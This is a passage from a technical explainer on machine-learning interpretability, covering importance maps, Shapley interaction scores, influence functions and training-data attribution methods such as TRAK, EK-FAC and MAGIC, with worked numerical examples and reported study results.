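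The comparison with a blank map is a harsh test because it penalises a method for everything it highlights outside the trigger. A person might still notice the trigger on a map that failed, but a map that highlighted only one pixel of the trigger would have passed.

In practice, people looking for unwanted behaviour in a model don't know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly, Abelson and Kim trained models to rely on artefacts they had added to the images. The explanations they tested were ineffective when the user didn't already know which artefact to look for. Artefacts such as a blurred background were especially hard to detect, because a blur has no particular location for a map to highlight. Importance maps also sometimes made a model appear to rely on an artefact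 when it didn't.

LIME could expose the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" more easily than a reliance on blur, because it scores each word separately but has no separate score for blur. Word-level importance scores later helped people find small edits that made another text classifier fail (Ziegler et al., 2022). The method took a lot of human effort and only found failures close to an existing example.

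### Deleting transistors from a chip

Even perfectly accurate measurements of importance can be a poor guide to how a machine works. Jonas and Kording (2017) showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* using the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Engineers understand this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out using an arithmetic unit and small stores of data called registers, and moves on to the next. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors and tried the standard methods of neuroscience on the simulation, including the lesion study, in which a researcher disables one part of a brain and observes what the animal can no longer do.

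Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might conclude that certain transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. They call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as ones that add two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs the broken circuit. The results would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

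Each measurement correctly showed whether a certain game starts without a certain transistor, but the full set of results doesn't describe instructions, registers or addition. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one sum, instead of running a whole game.

An importance map usually offers less than a lesion study of a processor, which disables individual transistors. Occlusion removes parts of the input and leaves the model's internals intact. A network may be organised quite differently from a chip, which limits the comparison. Still, deleting transistors did not reveal the processor's steps, so it would be surprising if deleting words revealed a model's.

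### Gradients, more maps and direct queries

Defenders of importance scores can reply that any summary leaves things out. An average doesn't determine the numbers behind it, but averages are still useful. Some of the sharing is also deliberate, since Leavitt and Morcos want two networks to receive identical maps if they have the same outputs across a dataset. AND, OR and the mean differ only when one word is missing, so under that requirement they would have to share a map if the dataset contained only complete and empty reviews.

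Bilodeau and colleagues agree that a summary must give some pairs of models the same scores, but they argue that for complete and linear methods, some of those pairs differ in the respect the user is asking about. An average income is still useful to someone who wants to know total income. Likewise, a Shapley value is useful to someone who wants to know the average gain from adding a feature, taken over all the orders in which features can be added, but few people who look at a highlighted word want to know that.

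Bilodeau and colleagues prove that another method, the gradient, reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, as long as the change in that feature is small enough. How small depends on the model, and the gradient doesn't provide this information. For example, if a bank's model rejects everyone with an income below 30,000 and approves everyone else, the gradient is zero for an applicant with 29,900. An extra 50 would indeed change nothing, but an extra 100 would get the applicant approved. The result also doesn't cover deleting a word from a sentence, because that isn't a tiny change.

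A second map helps distinguish the five models in the table, but running the models on the second input would do the same without any scores. At (1, 0), the Shapley values are (0, 0) for AND, (1, 0) for OR and (0.5, 0) for the mean, and they also separate XOR from the constant. Only x₁ differs from the baseline there, so its score is the output at (1, 0) minus the output at (0, 0).

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study this question in general for tabular data. They start from a class of functions that the model might belong to, given what the user knows. An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the model's output at the explained input had left open. They prove the following:

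- SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. It is informative if the user knows a limit on the depth.
- Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. They are informative if the user knows a limit on how steep the function is and how quickly its slope can change.
- Where SHAP and gradients are uninformative for one input, they remain so for any finite number of inputs.

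The last result holds because a sufficiently flexible function can match each map through its behaviour in very small regions while doing anything at the other points a user might check. The definition covers only what a user can exclude with certainty. People often accept conclusions that are only likely, and Günther and colleagues leave that kind of reasoning to future work. They still consider maps a reasonable heuristic for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong hint does little harm, and they suggest supplying information about the model's complexity along with the map.

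The most dependable alternative is to test the model directly. To find out whether a watermark affects an X-ray classifier, one can alter the watermark many times and look at the outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a ten-pixel watermark and a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs give a more than 90% chance of detecting an effect larger than 1%, with no false positives. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the approach is impractical for large regions unless one knows more about the model.

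Someone also has to suspect the watermark before they can test it with a direct query. Importance maps can still help find features to test.

### Scores for combinations of words

If the trouble with AND, OR and XOR is that the words work together, a natural remedy is to score combinations as well. For two inputs, the interaction score is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't account for:

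I₁₂ = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

Sarpong and Commey describe a general version, the Shapley-Taylor index, which divides the output among all groups of parts up to a chosen size. With a maximum size of one, it returns ordinary Shapley values. With a maximum size of two, it gives the five models these scores:

| Model | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 |
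| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is now different. An ordinary Shapley value is the word's own score plus half the pair's score, and that sum is 0.5 for AND, OR and the mean. The new table is also enough to compute the output for any combination of the two words. For example, XOR at (1, 1) is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

The pair's score alone is still ambiguous. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) observes that interaction scores have a strength and a sign, but that a negative score can mean either that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. OR is an example of substitution, with a pair score of −1. The function x₁ − x₁x₂, which outputs 1 when the first word is present without the second, also has a pair score of −1, but here the second word cancels the first, as "not" might cancel "good". The single-word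 scores differ between these two cases, so a user needs the whole list to tell them apart.

The full list of combinations grows quickly. Twenty words form 190 pairs and 2²⁰ (1,048,576) subsets. Until recently, methods that score interactions by going through every combination were limited to about 20 parts.

*SPEX* (2025) avoids this by relying on only a few combinations having much effect on a language model's output. It uses a Fourier transform to rewrite the output as a sum of terms, one for each subset of parts, then searches for the few large terms. Many common importance and interaction scores are easy to calculate from those terms. The method can handle about 1,000 parts, but it needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 parts and groups of up to five.

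*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of language model runs by a factor of about ten. It builds on the observation that when a large group of words matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. The method deletes random sets of words, runs the language model on what remains, and trains a second model, which takes less compute, to predict the results. The second model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Such trees are good at learning nested groups. The method then extracts the interactions from the trees and keeps the strongest. In two of the tasks, about 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

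Butler and colleagues tested the method on film reviews of 256 to 512 words, two kinds of question answering, and images with captions. They measured how well the scores predicted the model's outputs when random parts of the input were removed. Scores with interactions did roughly 15% to 25% better than LASSO, which fits a weighted sum of single parts and keeps only a few of them. The interaction scores also kept improving with more runs of the model after LASSO had stopped. The paper cites an earlier finding that SHAP scores do worse on this measure than always predicting the average output. Interactions are evidently a substantial part of what these models compute, and single-word scores don't capture them.

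Better interaction scores therefore bring us closer to knowing a model's function. With all 1,048,576 scores for a twenty-word text, we could calculate the model's output for every way of deleting words from that text, though not for a text with different words. We would still not know how the model computes those outputs. A network can compute AND by multiplying its two inputs, or by adding them, subtracting 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. Both procedures give the same output for all four combinations of present and missing words, so every interaction score is also the same. Butler and colleagues similarly regard their method, which identifies the combinations of inputs that matter, as preparation for studying how the model computes with them.

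## How is an output traced to the training examples behind it?

Measuring every review's leave-one-out effect for a network trained on 50,000 film reviews would require training 50,000 more networks. Most influence methods instead estimate these effects from the original network or a handful of networks. How accurate the estimates are is a separate question from what the top-ranked examples contain and whether even exact scores would describe the model's procedure.

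### The influence function

The standard estimate, called the influence function, comes from the statistics of the 1970s. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, set out the derivation. Training searches for the weights w that minimise the average loss over N examples:

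J(w) = (1/N) × [ L(z₁, w) + … + L(z_N, w) ]

The loss L(z, w) measures how far the output on example z is from the desired one. To remove an example gradually, subtract a growing amount ε of its loss:

J(w) − ε L(z, w)

At ε = 0 this is the original average, and at ε = 1/N the example has dropped out. The best weights move as ε grows. The estimate takes the rate at which they start to move and assumes that they keep moving at that rate all the way to 1/N. Three facts give the rate:

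1. At the original minimum w*, the slope of J is zero in every direction.
2. After a small move Δw, the slope of J is about HΔw. Here H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives that describes how J curves.
3. At the new minimum, this slope equals the slope of the subtracted term, so HΔw ≈ ε∇L(z, w*).

Solving for Δw and setting ε to 1/N gives the change in the weights. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a query q, the input whose output we want to explain, turns this into a change in the query's loss:

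score(z, q) = (1/N) × ∇L(q, w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, w*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇L(z, w*) points in the direction in which the training example's loss rises fastest, and removing the example lets the weights move this way. The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the data, which keeps the weights nearly in place in directions where the average loss rises steeply but lets them move far in flat directions. The gradient ∇L(q, w*) measures how much this movement changes the query's loss. A positive score means that removing the example would raise the query's loss, so the example helped.

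A regression with one weight shows how good the estimate can be. Fit y = wx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), with half the squared error as the loss. The best w is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which is 8/6, or 1.333. Without (1, 3) it is 5/5, or exactly 1, so the true change is −0.333. For the influence estimate, the gradient of the loss on (1, 3) is (1.333 − 3) × 1 = −1.667, and the Hessian is the average of x², which is 2. The estimated change is

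(1/3) × (1/2) × (−1.667) = −0.278

The estimate has the right sign but is a sixth too small, because the Hessian still includes (1, 3). The true change is −1.667/5 and the estimate is −1.667/6. For a query at x = 3, removing (1, 3) lowers the model's output from 4 to 3, while the estimated output is 3.17. The error shrinks as the dataset grows. With a hundred copies of each of the other two points, the estimate is within 0.2% of the true change.

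### Why the derivation fails for neural networks

The derivation assumes that J has a single minimum and that training reaches it. Engineers usually stop training a neural network earlier, to save computing or because further training makes the network worse on new data. The slope of J isn't zero at that point, so a retrained network may differ mostly because it trained for longer. J may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, and then the formula no longer describes a minimum. The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a similar matrix that never has downward curvature, and add a small constant λ to its diagonal, which is called damping. Many different sets of weights also fit the data about equally well, and which one training reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the examples.

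Bae and colleagues measured how much this matters by retraining without one random example, for 20 different examples. For logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single minimum, the estimates matched retraining well. For five networks that recognise handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss was between −0.08 and 0.12. A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. These correlations are rough because they are based on only 20 deletions, but none suggests much agreement.

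They then split the discrepancy into five parts. Two are errors, which come from extrapolating in a straight line and from inverting the Hessian only approximately. The other three are differences between retraining and what the formula describes. The formula starts from the trained weights instead of from scratch, includes damping that holds the weights near their old values, and leaves out the effect of extra training. In every network they tested, these three differences contributed more to the discrepancy than the two errors did.

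The formula therefore approximates something other than retraining, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the weights that minimise

mismatch(w, wˢ) − ε L(z, w) + (λ/2) × ‖w − wˢ‖²

where wˢ are the trained weights. The mismatch compares the new and old outputs, averaged over the training data. For the squared-error loss above, it is half the squared difference. In other words, the network gets worse at one example while its outputs on the training data and its weights stay as close as possible to what they were. For the five digit networks, influence estimates had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.99 with this quantity.

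Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give "accurate answers to a different question", and that these answers are still good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. But these answers don't help someone who wants to know what removing the data would do. Some later work, such as *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) on the influence of groups of examples, also compares its estimates with the response function rather than with retraining, so close agreement is little evidence about what retraining would produce.

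### Cheaper substitutes for the Hessian

The Hessian of a network with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. The main methods differ in what they use instead of the Hessian.

- Gradient similarity drops the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients directly. TracIn adds up such products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.
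- TRAK shrinks each gradient to a shorter list of numbers by random projection, corrects for curvature among those numbers, and averages over several networks.
- TrackStar also compresses the gradients. It estimates curvature from how the compressed gradients of training examples and queries vary together.
- EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and builds the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices.
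- Datamodels use no gradients. Researchers retrain the network on many random subsets of the data and fit a weighted sum that predicts the output from which examples were present, much as LIME does with the words of an input.

Datamodels require the most compute, since each subset of the training data needs its own training run. The other methods need a gradient for each training example, which takes about one pass through the training data. TrackStar and EK-FAC need one or two more passes to estimate the curvature. Once TRAK has stored its compressed gradients, new queries take little compute. EK-FAC made influence functions practical for large language models, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights.

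Researchers usually evaluate these methods with the linear datamodeling score. They retrain the model many times, each time leaving out a random subset of the training data large enough to have a detectable effect. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of the removed examples to predict the change in the model's output. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, averaged over queries. Because it depends only on the ranking, a method can be wrong about the size of every effect and still get a perfect score of 1.

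The methods that need less compute score modestly on this measure. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, report 0.25 for EK-FAC on a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. They attribute much of the shortfall to the approximate curvature. Their method, ASTRA, which refines EK-FAC's answer over a few hundred iterations, scored about 0.5 in many settings. Averaging over networks trained with different random choices often raised this to 0.6, including for the convolutional network.

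Different kinds of methods also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models. The methods used gradients, a model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Their rankings of the training data agreed moderately within each kind and very little between kinds. The paper did not compare the methods with retraining, but methods that disagree this much can't all accurately estimate the effect of removing training examples.

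### Differentiating through the training run

The influence function uses only the final weights. Another approach is to follow an example's effect through training, one step at a time. In its simplest form, a training step is

w_{t+1} = w_t − η × [ c₁∇L(z₁, w_t) + … + c_B∇L(z_B, w_t) ]

where η is the learning rate, B is the number of examples in the batch for that step, and each c is normally 1. Setting an example's c to 0 at every step removes it from training. The final output is therefore a function of the c's, and the chain rule gives its derivative with respect to each of them, working backwards from the last step to the first. The calculation doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, and it takes account of when the network saw each example.

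The backward calculation needs the weights from every training step, and storing them takes a lot of memory. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, avoid this with a method called SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each one. They used six checkpoints, which takes about six times as much compute as EK-FAC influence functions. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC on almost every task. Its advantage was clearest for networks that had stopped training early or had trained on one dataset and then another. However, every method's correlation with the retraining results dropped sharply when they removed only one training example.

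*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative exactly. It uses REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). REPLAY saves the network at some training steps and reruns parts of training to recover the others. For a run of a million steps, it would need storage for roughly 60 copies of the network and about seven times the computing of ordinary training. In practice, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing as training, and each new query requires a new calculation. One query on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, took 15 minutes on a single processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. With many queries, TRAK and EK-FAC become faster than MAGIC, because their computing time hardly grows with the number of queries.

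Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by retraining with the same starting weights and order of examples, so that only the removed data differed. They removed a random 1% of the data in every row of the table except the last two. Those two rows are from *MathaMAGICal*, in which Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) later tested MAGIC on language models that they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic.

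| Method | Training | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK and EK-FAC | Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | 0.25 |
| MAGIC | Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | 0.96 |
| TRAK and EK-FAC | Fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model | About 0 |
| MAGIC | Fine-tuning of Gemma-2B | 0.97 |
| MAGIC | 100 steps in the training of a language model with 152 million weights | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| MAGIC | Full training of a language model with 86 million weights | 0.17 to 0.22 |

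MAGIC failed on the full run because the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with every step backwards. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵², and 44.7% of the scores overflowed the computer's number format. Lee and colleagues then capped the derivative, which kept the scores finite but left them close to chance. In one test on the smaller model, MAGIC failed after only 400 steps, with a correlation of −0.08, although those steps also used smaller batches. Gradient similarity at a single checkpoint had a correlation near zero even where MAGIC did well. Lee and colleagues left out TrackStar because it exceeded their computing budget.

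MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in the c's changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training set-ups are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it is usually enough to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as a fixed starting point, but MAGIC then doesn't measure the influence examples had during those early steps.

The formula must match the training procedure too. Several methods that follow the training run assume the simple update above, but most large networks train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the update for each weight separately. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of dropping an example from a single training step. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects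 from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for a Llama model with a billion weights. The estimates were less accurate at higher learning rates and when more training followed the dropped example.

Attempts to reduce the computation MAGIC needs have so far lost much of its accuracy. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) runs each backward calculation on a weighted combination of queries. With 50 calculations for 500 queries, its best method scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on a small language model, compared with 0.91 and 0.995 when each query was calculated separately. Studies with many queries therefore tend to use less accurate methods. For example, *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient similarity, TrackStar and a simpler version of EK-FAC because MAGIC and SOURCE scale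 poorly to many queries.

### Retraining is random

MAGIC's high correlations depend on repeating the same random choices. With different starting weights or a different order of examples, the output changes even if the data stay the same. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of any prediction about a retrained network into two parts:

(prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome

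The average and the variance are over the random choices. A better method can bring its predictions closer to the average outcome, but it can't reduce the variance. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random choices because people often want to know how an example affected one particular network, but the answer may be true only of that network. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of training text in runs with different random choices, batch sizes or optimizers, and the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Within a single run, such rankings had predicted the results of retraining well. Averaging MAGIC's scores over many runs would give the average effect, but each query would take three to five times as much computation as training does, for every run.

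Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose estimating how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs. In a small regression problem, removing one example shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A score that tracks only the average would miss most of the second example's effect. They also predicted which training images of digits, if removed, would make a network's outputs vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed this.

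Random variation also helps explain why methods do so badly on single examples. Suppose a query's loss varies with a standard deviation of about 0.05 when the random choices change, and removing an example shifts the average loss by 0.0005. To measure that shift with a standard error of half its size, a researcher would need 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call leave-one-out retraining "not broken, just noisy", and show that common methods can approximate the distribution of leave-one-out outcomes well even when they can't predict a single run.

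They also justify influence functions in a new way, by proving that, under certain conditions, the derivative through training converges to the influence function at whichever minimum training reaches, apart from a component along directions where the loss is flat. The learning rate must shrink towards zero, among other conditions, but the loss can have more than one minimum. In a small regression network, the two estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The proof doesn't cover most networks, because their training stops well before a minimum.

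## What does a list of influential training examples leave out?

If researchers could retrain a network as often as they liked, they could measure the exact leave-one-out effect of every training example, which is how much a given output would change if that example were removed from the training data. Even these exact influence scores may not be enough to predict how the network would respond to a different input, as a prediction test requires, with the training data and the network unchanged.

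Two models, each with a single weight w, show how. Model A, the regression from the previous section, outputs wx and is fitted to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). Model B outputs w × min(x, 6 − x), which rises in a straight line until x = 3 and then falls. The two formulas agree up to x = 3, and all the training points lie in that range, so both models learn the same w from the full data and from any part of it.

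| Training data | w | Both models at x = 3 | Model A at x = 5 | Model B at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three points | 1.33 | 4 | 6.67 | 1.33 |
| Without (1, 1) | 1.4 | 4.2 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Without (2, 2) | 2 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Without (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

In both models, removing each training point in turn changes the output at x = 3 by 0.2, 2 and −1. Even these exact effects don't show whether the output rises or falls as x goes from 3 to 5. The influence scores at x = 5 do differ between the models, but anyone who can calculate them can simply run the models at x = 5.

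### An output as a sum over training examples

Influence scores would come closer to describing a procedure if a network's output were just a combination of its training examples. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) proved in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that this is true in one sense for networks whose last layer is a weighted sum, which includes most networks.

Let h(x) be the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce for input x, and let w be the weights of the last layer. The output, before any conversion to a probability, is f(x) = w · h(x). Suppose training minimises the average loss plus a common penalty on large weights, λ‖w‖². Where training settles, the slope with respect to w is zero:

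(1/N) × [ ℓ₁′ h(x₁) + … + ℓ_N′ h(x_N) ] + 2λw = 0

Here ℓᵢ′ is the rate at which the loss on example i changes as the output for that example rises. Solving for w gives a weighted sum of the training examples' h(xᵢ), with coefficients αᵢ = −ℓᵢ′ / (2λN). Putting this back into the formula for the output gives

f(x) = α₁ × [h(x₁) · h(x)] + … + α_N × [h(x_N) · h(x)]

Each training example contributes a coefficient times a similarity. The similarity is large when the earlier layers produce similar numbers for the training example and the new input. Suppose there are three training examples with coefficients 1, −0.5 and 0.5, and their similarities to an input are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The output is

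1 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.85

The first example accounts for most of this, so it would be at the top of a list of influential examples. For another input, the coefficients stay the same but the similarities change. If the similarities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the output is −0.2. Computing these similarities requires running the new input through every layer of the network except the last, after which only one weighted sum remains. The formula therefore doesn't describe how the similarities are computed, which is nearly all of the network's procedure. Yeh and colleagues note that any number of layers can produce h, so the same formula applies to a network with two layers and one with a hundred.

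The sum is accurate. Yeh and colleagues took a trained image classifier, refitted its last layer so that the penalty condition held, and compared the sums with the classifier's real outputs. The correlation was almost 1 for both training images and new ones.

Other ways of scoring training examples have the same structure. In *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) proved that any score that meets five conditions is a coefficient that depends only on the training example, times a similarity between that example and the new input. One of the conditions is that an example with no effect on its own output has no effect on any other. Influence functions have this product form. Their similarity is the product of the gradients of the two outputs, with the inverse Hessian in between, so computing it for a new input again requires the network.

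Pedro Domingos went further in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), proving that ordinary gradient training always produces something close to a kernel machine, whatever the network's design. A kernel machine is an older kind of model that compares a new input with each training example using a similarity function called a kernel, multiplies each result by a coefficient, and adds them up. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) points out in discussing the theorem that people usually choose this kernel by hand before training. A common choice depends only on the distance between two inputs, so the training examples and their coefficients give a complete procedure that anyone can follow for a new input. Networks are harder to understand than these kernel machines because the kernel in Domingos's theorem comes from the network's own gradients,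 added up over the whole of training, and nobody can calculate it without the network.

A list of similar examples can still suggest what a network relies on. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) examines a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier correctly judged that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The training pairs that most supported this output had little to do with managers or passive verbs. In one, both sentences were "Because you're having fun". In another, "Inverse price caps" was paired with "Inward caps on price". In these pairs, the second sentence mostly repeats words from the first, which suggests that the classifier relies on overlapping words.

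That is a hypothesis about the procedure, and an importance map of the test sentence probably would not have prompted it. Han and colleagues found that importance maps and influence scores tended to agree when the model classified film reviews as positive or negative, but not on this task. But the hypothesis came from people reading the list, and they had reason to look for it because the test sentences came from a dataset built to detect such shortcuts.

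### What the top-ranked examples contain

Early lists often contained the same few examples for very different inputs. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test photographs. The lists had 50,000 entries in total but only 4,869 different images. Many top-ranked examples were mislabelled or unusual. A network fits such examples badly, so they have large gradients and affect many outputs. Dividing each score by a measure of the example's overall effect on the model raised the number of different images to about 26,430. Several later methods make a similar correction. It makes the lists more specific to the input, but the corrected score no longer estimates the effect of removing the example.

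*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reported that influential training passages became more abstractly related to the output as large language models grew. It also found that influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases appeared in the opposite order. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that these functions performed poorly in most settings. Part of their explanation is that a change in a model's weights need not bring a corresponding change in its behaviour.

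Facts are a convenient test because one can check whether a passage states them. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 8 billion weights on 365 million web passages. They used TrackStar to rank every passage for each of 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. They compared its rankings with those of BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and doesn't use the model.

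| | TrackStar | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| Average rise in the probability of the right answer after one more training step on a top-ten passage | 2.11 points | 0.83 points |

TrackStar was better than keyword search at finding passages that affect the model, but much worse at finding passages that state the fact. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact affected the model less than those TrackStar retrieved. The extra training step measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, which may differ from the effect of leaving it out from the beginning.

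Many of the influential passages supported the answer only indirectly. The model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may be guessing from an association between names and places. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results were noise, such as a gaming podcast for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit. Of the top-ten passages, 62% contained at least part of the answer's name. The top passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, but even for the largest model they didn't always do so.

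### Filtering out a property and retraining

A passage about the wrong Alemayehu could be at the top because it really taught the model something, or because the method made a mistake. To tell these apart, one needs to know where the model learned the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues arranged this in three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and separate the training sentences that have it from the rest.
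2. Train one model on all the sentences and another without the separated ones. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
3. Calculate influence scores for those questions and count how many of the top ten sentences come from the separated set.

The models were similar to GPT-2 and trained on up to 5.6 billion words and word fragments. Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and a model was right if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Filtering had a large effect on some patterns. Accuracy on words such as "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negative, fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

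Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each training sentence by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. The table gives the results for the best of three influence methods.

| Property | Example | Top ten from the separated set | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with words of quantity | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 51% | About equal |
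| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, in public-domain text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% | Lower |

Keyword search scored perfectly on reflexive pronouns because the two test sentences differ only in a word such as "himself". Its low scores on facts are also partly due to the subtraction. The correct and incorrect statements differ only in the answer, so subtracting leaves a search for just the answer's name. Keyword search did much better when the ranking used only the correct statement.

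The subtraction also makes the task easier than it would be in practice, where people rarely have a matching incorrect sentence. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked almost as well for "there", questions and facts, but it was not enough for reflexive pronouns or words that need a negative.

For the Wikipedia facts, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two things the fact connects, for example Paris but not France. Only 19% named both. Some of the one-name sentences may be real sources, because Sindlinger and colleagues also removed one-name sentences for less common names when they retrained. The 26% score is strict because they counted only sentences with both names as hits. Only 261 Wikipedia facts passed the retraining check, and the study used one training run for each amount of data.

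Many of the remaining grammatical examples were related to the pattern without containing it. "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", since the pronoun in both refers to the boy. Retraining shows that such indirect evidence can matter a great deal. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical patterns in small models trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contain it and retrained without the 60,000 most influential of the rest.

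Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequencies. This held for all 15 patterns in all five starting models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing the same number chosen by keyword search and, for the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, more than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern. The effect was specific to each pattern, since removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another pattern's lowered it by 0.3.

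Direct examples made up at most 34.1% of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any pattern, and less than 19% for all but one. Influence scores still succeeded in finding useful training data that nobody had thought to look for, so the low percentages that Sindlinger and colleagues found are not all due to errors by the influence methods. But the test covers large groups of sentences, so it provides little evidence about whether any single sentence is ranked correctly.

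The list also doesn't show which rule the models use to choose a pronoun. One of the test sentences is "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves", and the incorrect version ends in "herself". A model could get this right by finding the subject of "noticed", or by matching the pronoun to the first noun in the sentence. Training sentences with part of this structure could have taught either rule, and networks trained on the same data can learn different procedures. Finding out which rule a model uses would require looking inside it or testing it on a sentence where the two rules give different answers. In "The woman's sons hurt themselves", for example, matching the first noun would give "herself".

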